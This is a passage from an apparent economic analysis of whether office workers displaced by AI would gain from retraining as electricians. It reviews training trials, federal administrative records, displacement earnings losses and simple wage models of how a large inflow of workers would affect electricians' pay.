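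Recognised credentials are part of the explanation. Employers have little reason to pay for training that a worker could take to a competitor, so they probably provide too little of it. Katz and colleagues think the programmes fill that gap by teaching transferable skills that workers can prove they have. At Project QUEST, 40 percent of participants earned a college credential within 11 years, compared with 27 percent of the control group. Nearly all of the difference was in certificates and diplomas rather than degrees.

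Links with employers seem to matter because many participants came from groups that well-paying industries don't usually hire from, and a provider that employers trust can get such people considered for jobs. At Per Scholas, employers also helped shape the curriculum.

Screening is harder to assess. Both groups had passed it before the lottery, so it didn't distort the comparison, but the results apply only to people whom staff already expected to succeed.

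These trials don't prove which component raised earnings, because each tested the whole package. All four WorkAdvance providers offered the same components, but only one produced a lasting rise in average earnings, so the provider's skill, the local job market or the choice of industry must also have mattered.

A union electrical apprenticeship has most of these features: an entrance test, employers who help to run it and a recognised licence at the end. It also includes paid work, as does Year Up, a programme for disadvantaged young adults. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* describes Year Up as six months of training followed by a six-month paid internship. Year Up raised earnings by 30 percent, or $8,251, in the seventh year, according to Arnold Ventures. These similarities give good reason to expect apprenticeships to work more like sectoral programmes than like government-funded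 short courses. However, everyone in the Year Up trial was aged 18 to 24, and apprentices have to stay for four or five years rather than one.

### Would the results hold for office workers?

People are already citing these trials in the debate about AI. Quartz's *Manufacturing's Collapse Offers a Grim Playbook for AI's White-Collar Disruption* presents WorkAdvance and Project QUEST as examples of what worked after factory jobs disappeared. It puts their earnings gains at 11 to 40 percent, the range in an earlier version of the review by Katz and colleagues.

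But the participants earned much less than typical mid-career professionals and were younger. In the year before they enrolled, people in the Project QUEST trial had earned $13,323 on average, and those in the first Per Scholas trial $10,833. Average ages were between 30 and 33. Ten years after enrolling, participants in the second Per Scholas trial were earning an average of $44,765, almost exactly what the median customer service representative earned in May 2025. A programme can therefore greatly raise its participants' earnings and still lead to pay that would be no improvement for a call-centre agent and a large pay cut for a software developer.

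Per Scholas also turned away applicants who were qualified enough to find a job easily without its help. It would probably have turned away many former developers for this reason, so the trials provide almost no evidence about them.

Age itself may not be a serious obstacle. CBPP, a Washington think tank, reports that Project QUEST participants aged 25 to 64 were more likely than those aged 18 to 24 to earn at least $24,000 a year, and concludes that the older group benefited more. This is weak evidence, because older workers tend to earn more anyway.

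The displaced workers in the Workforce Investment Act trial are a much closer match for call-centre agents. About half were 43 or older, and their last jobs had paid an average of $15.65 an hour, or about $22 in 2025 money, close to the median of about $21.50 for customer service representatives. Few of them resembled developers. Only 18 percent had a bachelor's degree or higher, and 2 percent had last earned five or more times the federal minimum wage, or about $36 an hour. This trial represents call-centre agents best, but its result on training was inconclusive.

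The choice of industry also limits what the trials can show. Health-care jobs such as nursing still involve a lot of hands-on work, but a help-desk technician solves customers' problems by phone or on a screen, much as a call-centre agent does, and may be just as exposed to AI. A call-centre agent who retrained for help-desk work because of the Per Scholas results could face the same threat again. The results support training for an industry that is hiring, as IT support was in 2011, but they don't show that the same jobs will still be a good choice in 2027.

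None of these trials tested an electrical apprenticeship. The WorkAdvance programme closest to building work was in Brooklyn and trained people in environmental remediation, which means cleaning up hazards such as contaminated sites. It increased the share of people earning at least $40,000 in year seven but did not significantly raise average earnings. The case for retraining as an electrician therefore depends on the similarities between apprenticeships and the successful programmes, and on pay and completion figures for the trade.

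Other experiments have tested giving jobseekers only advice. In a Belgian experiment covering 100,000 recently unemployed people, researchers provided information about occupations with labour shortages and the training available for them. Recipients searched more for jobs in high-demand occupations, but they were no more likely to enrol in training for shortage jobs, and their employment didn't change (Leduc and Tojerow, 2025, *Closing the Mismatch*). In a trial with 11,000 Austrian jobseekers, information raised enrolment in training and completion by 18 to 27 percent but had no overall effect on employment (Lehner and Schwarz, 2026, *What Prevents Job Seekers from Training?*).

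Evidence from Belgian jobseekers suggests that telling displaced office workers to learn a trade would not by itself move large numbers of them into one. Advice alone is therefore unlikely to lower electricians' pay much or to solve the problem of displacement.

### Crowding out

A trial can show a large gain for its participants even when the number of people in work stays the same. Suppose a town has 100 jobseekers and 50 vacancies, and a lottery gives half the jobseekers expert help with their applications. Thirty of those with help find jobs, as do 20 of those without it. An ordinary trial would show employment rates of 60 percent with help and 40 percent without. But the same 50 jobs would have been filled without the programme, with about 25 going to each half, so the help only shifted about five jobs from one group to the other. This is called crowding out, when one jobseeker gains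 at another's expense.

To detect displacement, where jobseekers who get help take jobs that others would have got, researchers need to know what would have happened in a town with no programme at all. *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) used two lotteries to study a French programme that helped young, educated jobseekers find work. The first decided what share of eligible jobseekers in each of 235 local labour markets would be assigned to the programme: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. The second picked the individuals. The researchers could then compare two groups of jobseekers who were not assigned: those in areas where many others were, and those in areas where nobody was. If the programme only added jobs, the two groups should have done equally well.

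In a trial by Crépon and colleagues, young people assigned to a job-placement programme were more likely than the others to have found a stable job after eight months. The researchers concluded that this came partly at the expense of eligible jobseekers who were not assigned to it. The gains were also short-lived, and the programme had very little net benefit. Other jobseekers lost out most in weak labour markets and where participants competed mainly with other educated workers, and a wave of office layoffs would create both conditions.

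This casts some doubt on the most encouraging result of the Workforce Investment Act trial. Staff help with finding a job is close to what the French programme offered, and in the American trial people with and without that help were looking for work in the same areas. Other jobseekers may have lost some of the $3,296 to $7,133 that one group gained. A similar doubt applies to the sectoral programmes if they raise pay mainly by getting their graduates into better jobs, which other people might otherwise have had.

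Retraining people as electricians could displace fewer other workers than helping them with job applications, because it adds a skill. If contractors are turning down projects for lack of electricians, an extra one allows more work to go ahead. But people have to compete for training, and union programmes receive an estimated seven to nine applications per place. A former developer who gets a place takes it from another applicant, quite possibly a 20-year-old without a degree. Unless the number of apprenticeships grows, helping office workers apply mostly changes who becomes an electrician rather than how many people do.

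If the number does grow, the concern shifts from places to pay, and ordinary trials are even less useful for studying pay. If all 700 people in the second Per Scholas trial had become electricians, they would have made up less than 0.1 percent of the trade. A group that small can't affect the national wage, so the trial would have measured the value of retraining at the existing wage.

An ordinary trial, even inside a very large programme, would not measure how retraining affects existing electricians' pay. Suppose so many people retrain that electricians' pay falls from $30 an hour to $27. The trial would compare graduates earning $27 with a control group still in other jobs, and would correctly show a smaller benefit from retraining. It would miss the $3 an hour lost by every electrician already in the trade, because they were in neither group. To measure that loss, researchers would have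 to copy the French design and randomise whole labour markets, training many extra electricians in some cities and none in others, and then wait at least four years for the apprentices to qualify.

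## Administrative records: what happened to workers who retrained

Government training programmes keep records of their trainees, and employers' payroll reports show what those trainees earned before and after. These records cover far more people than the trials did, including many displaced call-centre staff and clerks. But no lottery decided who got training, so the results depend on how well researchers chose the people they compared with the trainees.

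### What job loss costs without retraining

Retraining should be judged against what a worker would earn without it, which is usually well below the old salary for someone who has lost a long-held job. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan produced the classic estimate of this loss in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992), following a 5 percent sample of Pennsylvania's employees from 1974 to 1986. The displaced workers had spent at least six years with one employer, and most were in their 30s or 40s when they left. To avoid counting people who had resigned or performed badly, the study concentrated on firms that had shrunk by more than 30 percent from their late-1970s peak. It compared these workers with similar long-serving workers who had kept their jobs.

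Workers' earnings began to fall about three years before they lost their jobs. Six years after the job loss, they still earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25 percent of their previous earnings, with little sign of recovery after the third year. The sample left out anyone who went a whole calendar year without wages, so most of the loss came from lower earnings among people who had found work again.

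Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers’ Long-Term Earnings Losses*, found something similar among people in Washington State who lost their jobs in the Great Recession. Their hourly pay dropped when they were displaced and recovered slowly. Only 17 percent of the loss came from leaving an employer that paid more than others.

In Pennsylvania, displaced factory workers who found other manufacturing jobs were earning 18 to 20 percent less than expected six years later, while those who left manufacturing were earning 38 percent less. Some of that gap probably reflects who moved, since people who could get another factory job had less reason to leave. Even so, it suggests that moving into an unfamiliar industry without any training for it is risky.

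The comparison of two 40-year-olds assumed that their next office job would pay 20 percent less. With a 25 percent loss instead, the call-centre agent would earn about $33,600 a year and the developer about $102,000. Even a 38 percent loss would leave the developer earning about $84,300, well above the retrained electrician's average of $60,400 a year. An ordinary displacement loss therefore strengthens the agent's case for retraining but is far too small to make retraining pay for the developer.

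The losses of displaced workers in Pennsylvania may overstate what office workers would lose. Five years after displacement, people from finance and services were losing $2,530 a year, compared with $11,200 for people from primary metals. The western half of the state was also in a deep slump, but Jacobson and colleagues estimated that average losses would have been only 30 percent smaller if the whole state's economy had been as strong as the Philadelphia area's.

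The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) gives more recent survey figures for 3.3 million people who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 that they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were working again. Among those who had moved from one full-time job to another, 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent in the survey two years earlier. The survey covers displacement for any reason, so the fall can't be attributed to AI. It also has no comparison group, and some of these people would have had pay rises if they had kept their jobs.

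### Exposed workers who took training

The most relevant study of retraining is *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025). Its revised version covers 1.9 million periods of occupational training that WIOA paid for between 2012 and 2024. Workers from highly exposed occupations who trained before 2020 later earned about $900 a quarter more than similar people who received only job-search help. By 2022–2024 the gain had risen to about $2,900 a quarter. The economists attribute the gains mainly to workers moving into less exposed occupations and, to a lesser extent, to the growth of courses that teach skills useful alongside AI.

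In the August 2025 version, Hyman and colleagues describe how they paired each trainee with someone who had used a job centre but had not trained. The two had left their programmes in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of occupations by AI exposure. Among the people who met these criteria, they chose the closest match on age, sex, race, education, location and several other characteristics. In the three quarters before the programme, the earnings of exposed trainees and their matches differed by only $80 a quarter.

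The table gives the August results in 2010 dollars and splits occupations at the median for AI exposure. The first two rows group trainees by the job they had lost, and the last two group the same people by the job they hoped to get.

| Trainees | Average quarterly earnings before | Gain per quarter over matched jobseekers |
|---|---|---|
| From more exposed occupations | $10,949 | $1,466 |
| From less exposed occupations | $9,680 | $1,945 |
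| Aiming for more exposed occupations | $11,530 | $1,039 |
| Aiming for less exposed occupations | $9,340 | $2,272 |

The August version stressed a "29 percent penalty" for people who trained for AI-intensive work. They gained $1,039, compared with $1,466 for exposed workers in general. In the last two rows, people aiming for less exposed work gained more than twice as much as those aiming for more exposed work. The revised version puts more weight on how returns grew over time, but in both versions exposed workers did well by moving away from exposed jobs. This supports the general idea behind telling a call-centre worker to learn a trade.

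These trainees also resemble displaced office workers more closely than the people in the sectoral trials did. Those from exposed occupations were 40 on average, and 35 percent had a college degree. They had been earning about $65,000 a year in 2025 dollars, more than the typical call-centre agent but less than the typical developer. The most common occupation among them was customer service representative.

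A gain of $1,466 a quarter is about 13 percent of what the trainees had earned before, and would make up roughly half of the 25 percent loss in Pennsylvania. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different people and periods, but it suggests that a typical trainee ends up earning more than an untrained jobseeker, though still less than if they had kept their old job.

Exposed trainees also spent nearly two quarters longer in their programmes than their matches did. If they earned nothing during that extra time and would otherwise have earned their old pay, they gave up about $20,800 and would need about three and a half years to earn it back. Many would have given up less, since 30 percent had a job when they enrolled. Apprentices largely avoid this cost.

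The main doubt is selection bias. Everyone in the study could get job-search help, but a caseworker had to approve training. Hyman and colleagues think this made entry to training partly random, but caseworkers could equally have approved the people they thought most likely to succeed. Also, 30 percent of trainees were working at enrolment, compared with 20 percent of their matches. The two groups' similar past earnings make large hidden differences less likely, but trainees may still have been more determined to change career. The trial of the earlier federal programme doesn't resolve this, because its estimates for training ranged from a large gain to a large loss.

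In the August version, the gains came mostly from the latest years, when employers were unusually short of workers. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a training certificate helps more when employers have to consider people they would normally pass over. But they acknowledge that in an earlier review of more than 200 evaluations, programmes appeared to work better in weak labour markets. If their explanation is right, the $2,900 gain is a poor guide to what would happen after mass office layoffs, when many more jobseekers would be competing. Electrical work could be an exception if contractors were still short of staff.

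### How many people changed their line of work

Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, used the same kind of federal records and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They collected about 23 million completed periods of participation in WIOA programmes, mostly between 2017 and 2023. Where the records were adequate to determine it, 27 percent of participants returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. Only about 5 percent received any training. The rest got lighter help, such as job matching and careers advice.

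Jacobs and Canedy scored each person's outcome on an index from −1 to 1, where 0 means no change:

score = 0.5 × change in pay − 0.25 × change in routine mental work − 0.25 × change in routine manual work

People score well if their pay rises or their new occupation involves less routine work, which the researchers use to measure how easily computers and machines could take over an occupation. They adjust pay for inflation and average it over the three quarters before the programme and up to four quarters after it. They then rescale each change to run from −1 to 1.

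By this measure, 61 percent of people who trained ended up better off, against 58 percent of those who did not. More than three-quarters of trainees earned more afterward, but only 39 percent moved to an occupation with less routine mental work and 29 percent to one with less routine manual work. Trainees therefore succeeded mostly by earning more, often in work that was no safer from automation.

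Some of the increase in trainees' pay would probably have happened without the training. People tend to sign up for training after their earnings fall, perhaps because an employer has cut their hours, and their earnings often recover whether or not they train. Economists call this fall an "Ashenfelter dip". A before-and-after comparison attributes the whole recovery to training. It also makes training look more effective for people who start with very low pay, as the trainees did, because even an ordinary job raises their pay a lot.

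The results for displaced workers are more relevant here than the overall average. In WIOA's stream for displaced workers, 49 percent of participants had a positive score, compared with 66 percent in the stream for other adults, most of whom were close to the poverty line. Displaced workers had more pay to recover. Participants with more education were also less likely to have positive outcomes, which would matter for former developers.

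The index covers only about 230,000 of the 23 million cases, or 1 percent, because a score requires an occupation and earnings both before and after the programme. The missing people include many who dropped out or left without finding work. Suppose 100 people finish a course, 30 find no job and 42 of the other 70 earn more than before. The success rate is 42 percent if everyone counts, but 60 percent if the researchers drop the 30 who have no later earnings. Jacobs and Canedy say their own results are almost certainly too favourable for this reason.

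They also calculated a version based on industry instead of occupation, which let them use nearly half of the records. The share with positive scores fell to 58 percent for people who trained and 48 percent for those who did not. Industry is a cruder measure of what people do at work, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. But the fall is consistent with the suspicion that the best-documented participants are unusually successful.

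Hyman and colleagues also left out people without earnings, and their August results use only about 108,000 of 1.67 million training periods. Leaving those people out is less of a problem in their study because they did so for both trainees and their matches. When they added people with no earnings back in, the gains hardly changed.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies covered different people. Hyman and colleagues measured the gains of people who trained, whereas about 95 percent of the people in Jacobs and Canedy's records did not train. The figures of 27 and 45 percent therefore mostly describe jobseekers who received help finding work, many of whom understandably looked for the kind of work they already knew. In the August version of Hyman and colleagues' study, only a small share of trainees returned to the same detailed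 occupation.

The two studies also measure different threats. A clerk who becomes an analyst may do less routine work, which counts as progress on Jacobs and Canedy's index, but become more exposed to AI. Jacobs and Canedy accept this, but they chose routine work because they wanted to know how well the programmes had protected workers from the automation of that time, and AI had displaced few people, if any, before 2023. Exposure to AI is the more useful measure for someone worried about losing a job to AI in 2027.

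The two studies also use different comparisons. Jacobs and Canedy's main figures compare people with their own past, and the share with positive scores fell from 65 percent in 2020 to 48 percent in 2023. The gains that Hyman and colleagues found rose over much the same period. These findings can both be true. If trainees' pay falls by 2 percent while similar jobseekers' pay falls by 12 percent, the programme looks like a failure in a before-and-after comparison even though training helped.

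Jacobs and Canedy also matched trainees with similar people who had not trained, and found that training lowered the index score very slightly, by 0.009. This disagreement is harder to explain, but the index may be part of the reason, because it measures changes in pay roughly as percentages. Someone who goes from $500 a quarter to $5,000 counts for more than ten times as much as someone who goes from $10,000 to $12,000. Large rebounds among people who had been earning almost nothing could therefore hide a steady gain of $1,500 a quarter among the rest. The matches were also less satisfactory, because the researchers had to use many of the untrained people more than once.

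Hyman and colleagues have the better evidence on whether exposed workers earn more after training, because they measured earnings in dollars and compared people from similar jobs. Jacobs and Canedy are more informative about the system as a whole. A programme can work well for the people it trains and still do little about mass displacement if it trains only one participant in twenty.

Neither study follows people for more than a year after they leave. That could make retraining look worse than it is, since people who change industry often start on low pay and catch up later. Jacobs and Canedy give the example of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. The benefits of its retraining can take years to appear, though people often regard the retraining as a failure.

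Trade Adjustment Assistance has also offered wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Recent evidence cited by Jacobs and Canedy suggests that it gets people back to work sooner and raises their total long-term earnings. A developer would usually lose money by becoming an electrician, so wage insurance might help more than a training place.

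### Does age matter?

Jacobs and Canedy found that outcomes worsened steadily with age. The share of participants with positive scores was 65 percent at ages 20 to 24, 56 percent at 40 to 44 and 50 percent at 55 to 59. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), the published version of the Pennsylvania study, seems to contradict this, finding that losses depended only slightly on age.

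The results again differ because the comparisons differ. Young people's pay tends to rise quickly whatever they do, so they are more likely than older people to earn more after a programme than before it. The Pennsylvania study allowed for normal changes in pay with age and measured how far displaced workers had fallen behind. Also, most of Jacobs and Canedy's participants received no training, so their figures are weak evidence of whether a 45-year-old learns less from a course than a 25-year-old does.

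Age alone isn't a strong reason to expect training to fail for a worker of 40, since the exposed trainees who gained $1,466 a quarter were 40 on average. The outlook is worse for people in their late 50s, who have trouble finding any job. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, 57.3 percent of displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were back at work, compared with 72.9 percent of those aged 25 to 54. Someone who starts a five-year apprenticeship at 57 also has little time left to earn full pay.

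### Apprenticeships and other destinations

Jacobs and Canedy's results for apprenticeships come closest to showing what happens when office workers retrain as electricians. Among people in registered apprenticeships, which meet official standards, 71 percent had positive scores. The share was the same for customised training, which is designed for a particular employer. Only job-readiness training had a higher share, at 73 percent, and its participants tended to move into more routine mental work.

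Apprentices were more likely to come out ahead, but usually not by much. Their average score was 0.05, barely above the 0.04 for people who received no training, and the pay component of the score was the same for both groups. Some may still have been on apprentice wages when the researchers measured their pay, in which case the results would not yet reflect the benefit of qualifying.

Matching apprentices with similar participants gives a clearer advantage, of 0.038 on the index. This estimate is fragile because it rests on 1,483 pairs, and the matching left noticeable differences in education and in whether people already had a job. Employers also choose their apprentices, and they may pick people who would have done well anyway. Before matching, the apprentices averaged 28 years old, compared with 37 for other participants. The result is encouraging for apprenticeships in general, but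 most of the apprentices were well short of mid-career, and the figures cover every trade.

Some office workers moved into manual jobs after training. In the August version of their study, Hyman and colleagues ranked 23 broad occupational groups by how well trainees moved into better-paid, more AI-intensive work. Office and administrative support came 22nd, largely because customer service representatives tended to become truck drivers and movers instead. These moves are a poor result only if the aim is to keep them working with AI, and they are some of the best evidence that call-centre staff will take physical jobs.

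Computing occupations came near the top of the same ranking, meaning that trainees from those jobs tended to move towards more exposed work. Some may have had few courses to choose from, and their choices before 2023 reflected a better market for computing skills. Still, nothing in the records suggests that displaced programmers tended to retrain for manual work.

Electrical work wasn't among the main occupations that trainees entered in either study. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, 16.1 percent of people who had trained became heavy-truck drivers, by far the most common occupation. The next most common were registered nurse (5.2 percent) and licensed practical nurse (4.8 percent). Truck driving and nursing are also physical jobs, so they offer a displaced call-centre worker some of the same protection from AI as a trade does.

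Only 12,893 of the roughly 1.08 million training periods in the records were registered apprenticeships, or fewer than 2,000 a year. Even if all the apprentices had been former office workers training as electricians, they would have increased the number of electricians by less than a quarter of one percent a year. Federal retraining on that scale could not have noticeably affected electricians' pay.

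## What economic models predict when many workers enter one occupation

Federal retraining has been too small to show how many new workers entering the trade at once would affect electricians' pay. Economic models can at least show which facts the effect depends on.

### The wage formula

In the hypothetical town with 100 electricians on $30 an hour, ten extra workers lowered pay by about 5 percent when both elasticities were 1. The same reasoning works for any numbers. The inflow is s, the elasticity of labour demand is η (eta), the elasticity of labour supply is ε (epsilon), and d is the percentage by which employers would want more electricians even if pay stayed the same, for example because somebody is building a data centre.

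If pay changes by x percent, two other things change with it:

electricians wanted: d − ηx

electricians willing to work: s + εx

When pay falls, x is negative, so employers want more people and fewer are willing to work. Pay settles where the two changes are equal:

d − ηx = s + εx

x = (d − s) / (η + ε)

If demand doesn't change, the percentage change in pay is −s / (η + ε). With an inflow of 10 percent and both elasticities at 1, that is −10 / 2, the same 5 percent fall as before. If a new project also made contractors want 4 percent more electricians, pay would fall by 3 percent, to $29.10. If demand grew by more than the inflow, pay would rise.

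Like the inflow, d leaves out what happens every year, such as the usual number of new buildings that need wiring. A 3 percent fall in pay means electricians earn 3 percent less than they otherwise would have, so their pay could still be rising in dollars.

If demand doesn't change, employment in the trade grows by the inflow multiplied by η / (η + ε). When both elasticities were 1, ten newcomers added only five workers. If the supply elasticity (ε) is 2, pay falls less (by 3.3 percent rather than 5), but about seven people leave or stay away for every ten who arrive. Many workers can therefore be crowded out even when pay falls only slightly. Those who leave usually lose less than the full pay cut, because they have an alternative that is nearly as good.

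### What the elasticities might be for electricians

When electricians' pay falls, employers can use electricians in place of other inputs, though licensing rules limit this. They can also sell more electrical work because the price has come down. How much more depends on how much of the customer's bill is wages. Suppose wages make up half the price of rewiring a house, and customers buy 1 percent more for every 1 percent off the price. A 10 percent pay cut then lowers the price by 5 percent, and contractors need 5 percent more electricians, so the elasticity of demand for electricians is only 0.5.

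The elasticity could be even lower for a data centre. If electricians' wages were 5 percent of the total cost, the same 10 percent pay cut would make the building only 0.5 percent cheaper, which would lead to almost no extra construction. Demand for emergency repairs also responds little to price, because people with no power don't wait for a better deal. Demand for optional jobs, such as extra sockets, a car charger or a kitchen renovation, responds more. The elasticity should also grow with time, as customers hear about lower prices and plan new projects.

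A low elasticity can help electricians as well as hurt them. It makes the formula's denominator small, which magnifies the effect of both shortages and gluts on pay. During a shortage, a technology company that needs a building wired by a fixed date will pay far more rather than go without electricians. If too many people then train, pay has to fall a long way before employers hire the extra electricians.

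*The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous* (Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique, 2025) gives the most detailed estimates of labour supply to different occupations. It uses German social security records to measure how often workers moved between 120 occupations. If many people switch between two occupations in ordinary times, many others are probably close to switching, and a small change in pay would move them. The average supply elasticity was about 2.1, ranging from 0.3 for doctors and pharmacists to 3.8 for nursery teachers. It tended to be lower where certification and regulation were stricter.

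In the simplest case, where pay in one occupation doesn't affect pay in others, their model reduces to the formula above. They set the demand elasticity at 2.1, a value based on earlier research rather than their own estimate. With that value, a 1 percent inflow would lower pay by about 0.24 percent in an average occupation and 0.42 percent in one as closed as medicine.

Electricians probably fall between those two, since they need a licence but not a medical degree. Plasterers were in the middle of the German ranking, at about 2.1. But these elasticities come from full-time male workers in West Germany from 1975 to 1984, so they are only a rough guide to American electricians in 2027. The demand figure is even rougher, because it describes how employers across a whole economy substitute between occupations. The rewiring and data-centre examples suggest the right number for electricians could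 be well below 2.1.

The German study by Böhm and colleagues also found that demand for similar occupations tended to rise or fall together. When demand for motor vehicle drivers fell, for instance, it also fell in the jobs they could most easily move to, so few drivers left and their wages dropped sharply. If displaced office workers entered only electrical work, some electricians could move to plumbing or to heating and air conditioning. But if office workers followed the general advice to "learn a trade" and entered every trade at once, those alternatives would get worse too. The supply elasticity would then in effect be lower than estimates based on past moves between occupations, and electricians' pay would fall further.

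An inflow of electricians also lowers local pay less when it is confined to one town, because some of them can look for work in the next state. Moving doesn't help when the inflow is national, because other states have too many electricians as well.

### When pay can't fall

The formula assumes that pay adjusts until everyone who wants work has it. In much of the trade it can't, because a union contract fixes the hourly rate, often for several years. If the hypothetical town had such a contract at $30, contractors would still hire only 100 electricians after ten newcomers qualified, and ten people would be out of work at any given time.

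If the 110 electricians shared the work equally, each would work about 91 percent of a full year, and average annual earnings would fall from $60,000 to about $54,500 even though the hourly rate stayed the same. They could be better off with flexible pay. With a demand elasticity of 2 and nobody leaving the trade, pay would drop to about $28.50 an hour, and all 110 could work the whole year for $57,000. A fixed rate protects electricians' average income better only if the demand elasticity is below 1. It may also protect some electricians much better than others, because if contractors keep the people they know, the newest members could spend the most time waiting for work.

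A surplus of electricians can eventually lower a fixed union rate. Non-union contractors can hire the unemployed electricians at lower pay and underbid union firms, which weakens the union's bargaining position when its contract comes up for renewal. But for a few years, the first signs of a surplus could be longer waits between jobs and less overtime, so electricians could be worse off even if their hourly pay held steady.

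Limits on training take effect even earlier. If the number of apprenticeships doesn't grow, s is zero however many office workers apply, and electricians' pay doesn't change. School-leavers who lose places to office workers may end up in worse-paid jobs, which statistics on electricians wouldn't show.

Electricians therefore have a financial reason to resist any expansion of training. It would benefit displaced workers and school-leavers, as well as contractors, who would have more people to hire. But if training expands during a boom, the additional workers qualify four or five years later, when the boom may be over.

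### Apprentices compete first, experienced electricians later

The analysis so far has assumed that all electricians are interchangeable, but apprentices and experienced electricians do different work. A former call-centre agent in the first year of an apprenticeship competes with other apprentices and with helpers. Experienced electricians' work includes supervising apprentices, so they may gain when more apprentices arrive.

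Extra apprentices can raise or lower experienced electricians' pay. They make electrical work cheaper, so customers order more of it, and every additional job needs somebody qualified in charge. But contractors can also give apprentices tasks that experienced electricians used to do. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can do this. It is the percentage by which contractors raise the ratio of apprentices to experienced electricians when apprentices' relative pay falls by 1 percent. In a standard model with these two groups, experienced electricians' pay rises if this elasticity is lower than the elasticity of customers' demand for electrical work.

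Suppose that apprentices receive a tenth of the trade's total wages, that customers' demand elasticity is 1 and that the number of experienced electricians stays the same. The table shows what happens when the number of apprentices rises by 1 percent.

| Elasticity of substitution | Apprentices' pay | Experienced electricians' pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (apprentices need close supervision) | −1.9% | +0.1% |
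| 3 (apprentices can do much of the same work) | −0.4% | −0.07% |

In both cases apprentices' pay does worse than experienced electricians' pay, and the gap is wider when apprentices need close supervision.

Many union programmes set apprentices' pay as a percentage of the journey-level rate, so it can't fall independently of that rate. Contractors then take on fewer apprentices than the number who want to join, and the queue for places grows. Helpers' pay isn't tied to the journey-level rate in this way, so people who start as helpers while waiting for a place could find the job harder to get and worse paid.

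The gain for experienced electricians is temporary. After four or five years, the apprentices qualify and start to compete with the people who trained them for jobs. A 60-year-old electrician might retire before that happens, but a 35-year-old would face the extra competition for most of their career.

### A queue for the whole economy

The bottleneck in training also matters for people who never enter a trade. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which AI eventually takes over 35 percent of labour tasks and has already taken over a tenth of that share. The final share is the same on the model's slower and faster paths, but AI adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level on the slower path and 4.4 years on the faster one.

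Displaced workers join a queue for retraining and new jobs. When the queue is short, they get through it in about nine and a half months on average. As it lengthens, the number of people who complete it each year approaches a maximum, so each person waits longer. Some leave the labour force for good, perhaps for early retirement or disability benefits. They are more likely to leave when the wait is long and the new job pays badly.

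On the slower path, 8 percent of displaced workers leave permanently, compared with 26 percent on the faster one. Only the 26 percent figure is a prediction, because Levy Yeyati set up the model to reproduce the 8 percent figure, which comes from a January 2024 US survey of displaced workers. With half as much retraining capacity, the shares rise to 24 and 45 percent.

Nobody knows how many workers can move into new work each year. The main result assumes 2.6 percent of the workforce, which would be about 4.5 million people in the United States. That includes every route back into a job, with or without training. For comparison, the federal WIOA programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in the 2024 programme year.

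At the peak of the model's slower transition, each additional displaced worker costs the others in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Doubling capacity cuts that to 0.31 years. This is another form of crowding out, in which people compete for help and training as well as for vacancies. These results are a strong argument for expanding retraining before mass layoffs begin, if they are coming.

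Pay in the jobs that absorb displaced workers follows this equation:

pay = (workers there at the start / workers there now)^(1/σ)

Pay starts at 1, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of labour demand, which Levy Yeyati sets at 1.5. This is close to the wage formula with a supply elasticity of zero, since the workers already in those jobs never leave because of lower pay.

The paper prints no figure for the eventual fall in pay, but the equation implies one. The absorbing jobs start with 65 percent of the workforce. On the slower path, about another 29 percent eventually joins them, an inflow of 45 percent, and pay ends up about 22 percent lower. On the faster path it ends up about 18 percent lower, because more people have given up and fewer arrive. Pay does fall sooner on the faster path, when the newcomers arrive in a rush. (With an inflow this large, the simple formula would give 30 percent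 for the slower path. It is only accurate for small changes.)

The result depends heavily on σ. With the paper's alternative values of 3 and 6, the fall on the slower path would shrink to about 12 and 6 percent, respectively.

None of these estimates is a forecast for electricians. The absorbing jobs include everything AI doesn't take over, from nursing to driving, as well as work at firms that have already adopted AI. Electricians hold about half of one percent of US jobs, so their inflow could be far larger or smaller, relative to the size of the trade, than the inflow into the absorbing jobs as a whole. A nine-month average also doesn't describe an apprenticeship. The estimate is too gloomy in one respect, because AI in the model never raises demand for the workers it doesn't replace, so d is always zero.

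### When AI makes the trade easier

AI could increase the supply of electricians by letting more people do the work, in addition to any displaced office workers who retrain. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that the effect of automation on an occupation depends on which tasks it removes. Every job combines expert tasks, which need training, with simpler ones that almost anyone could do, and a worker must be able to do all the tasks that remain. Automating the simple tasks makes the remaining job harder, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. Pay falls when the expert tasks are automated, because more people qualify.

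Autor and Thompson's main example is two kinds of clerk whose jobs computers transformed after 1980. Accounting clerks lost simple tasks such as basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. By 2018 their pay had risen 39 percent and their numbers had fallen 32 percent, according to *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson's later essay on AI. Inventory clerks lost their most skilled tasks, such as tracking stock and calculating prices, and kept the counting and shelving. Their pay fell 13 percent while their numbers rose 175 percent.

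An influx of less skilled workers can't fully explain why employment of inventory clerks rose by 175 percent while their pay fell by only 13 percent, because the demand elasticity would have to be about 7. Demand for these clerks must also have grown, and the rise of online shopping is an obvious reason.

The pattern extends beyond clerks. Across 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018, those whose remaining tasks came to require more expertise tended to gain pay and lose workers, and the reverse happened where tasks came to require less. These are correlations, and expertise is measured by how specialised the words in official job descriptions are. But pay and employment moving in opposite directions is what a change in the supply of workers should produce, whereas a simple fall in demand would have lowered both.

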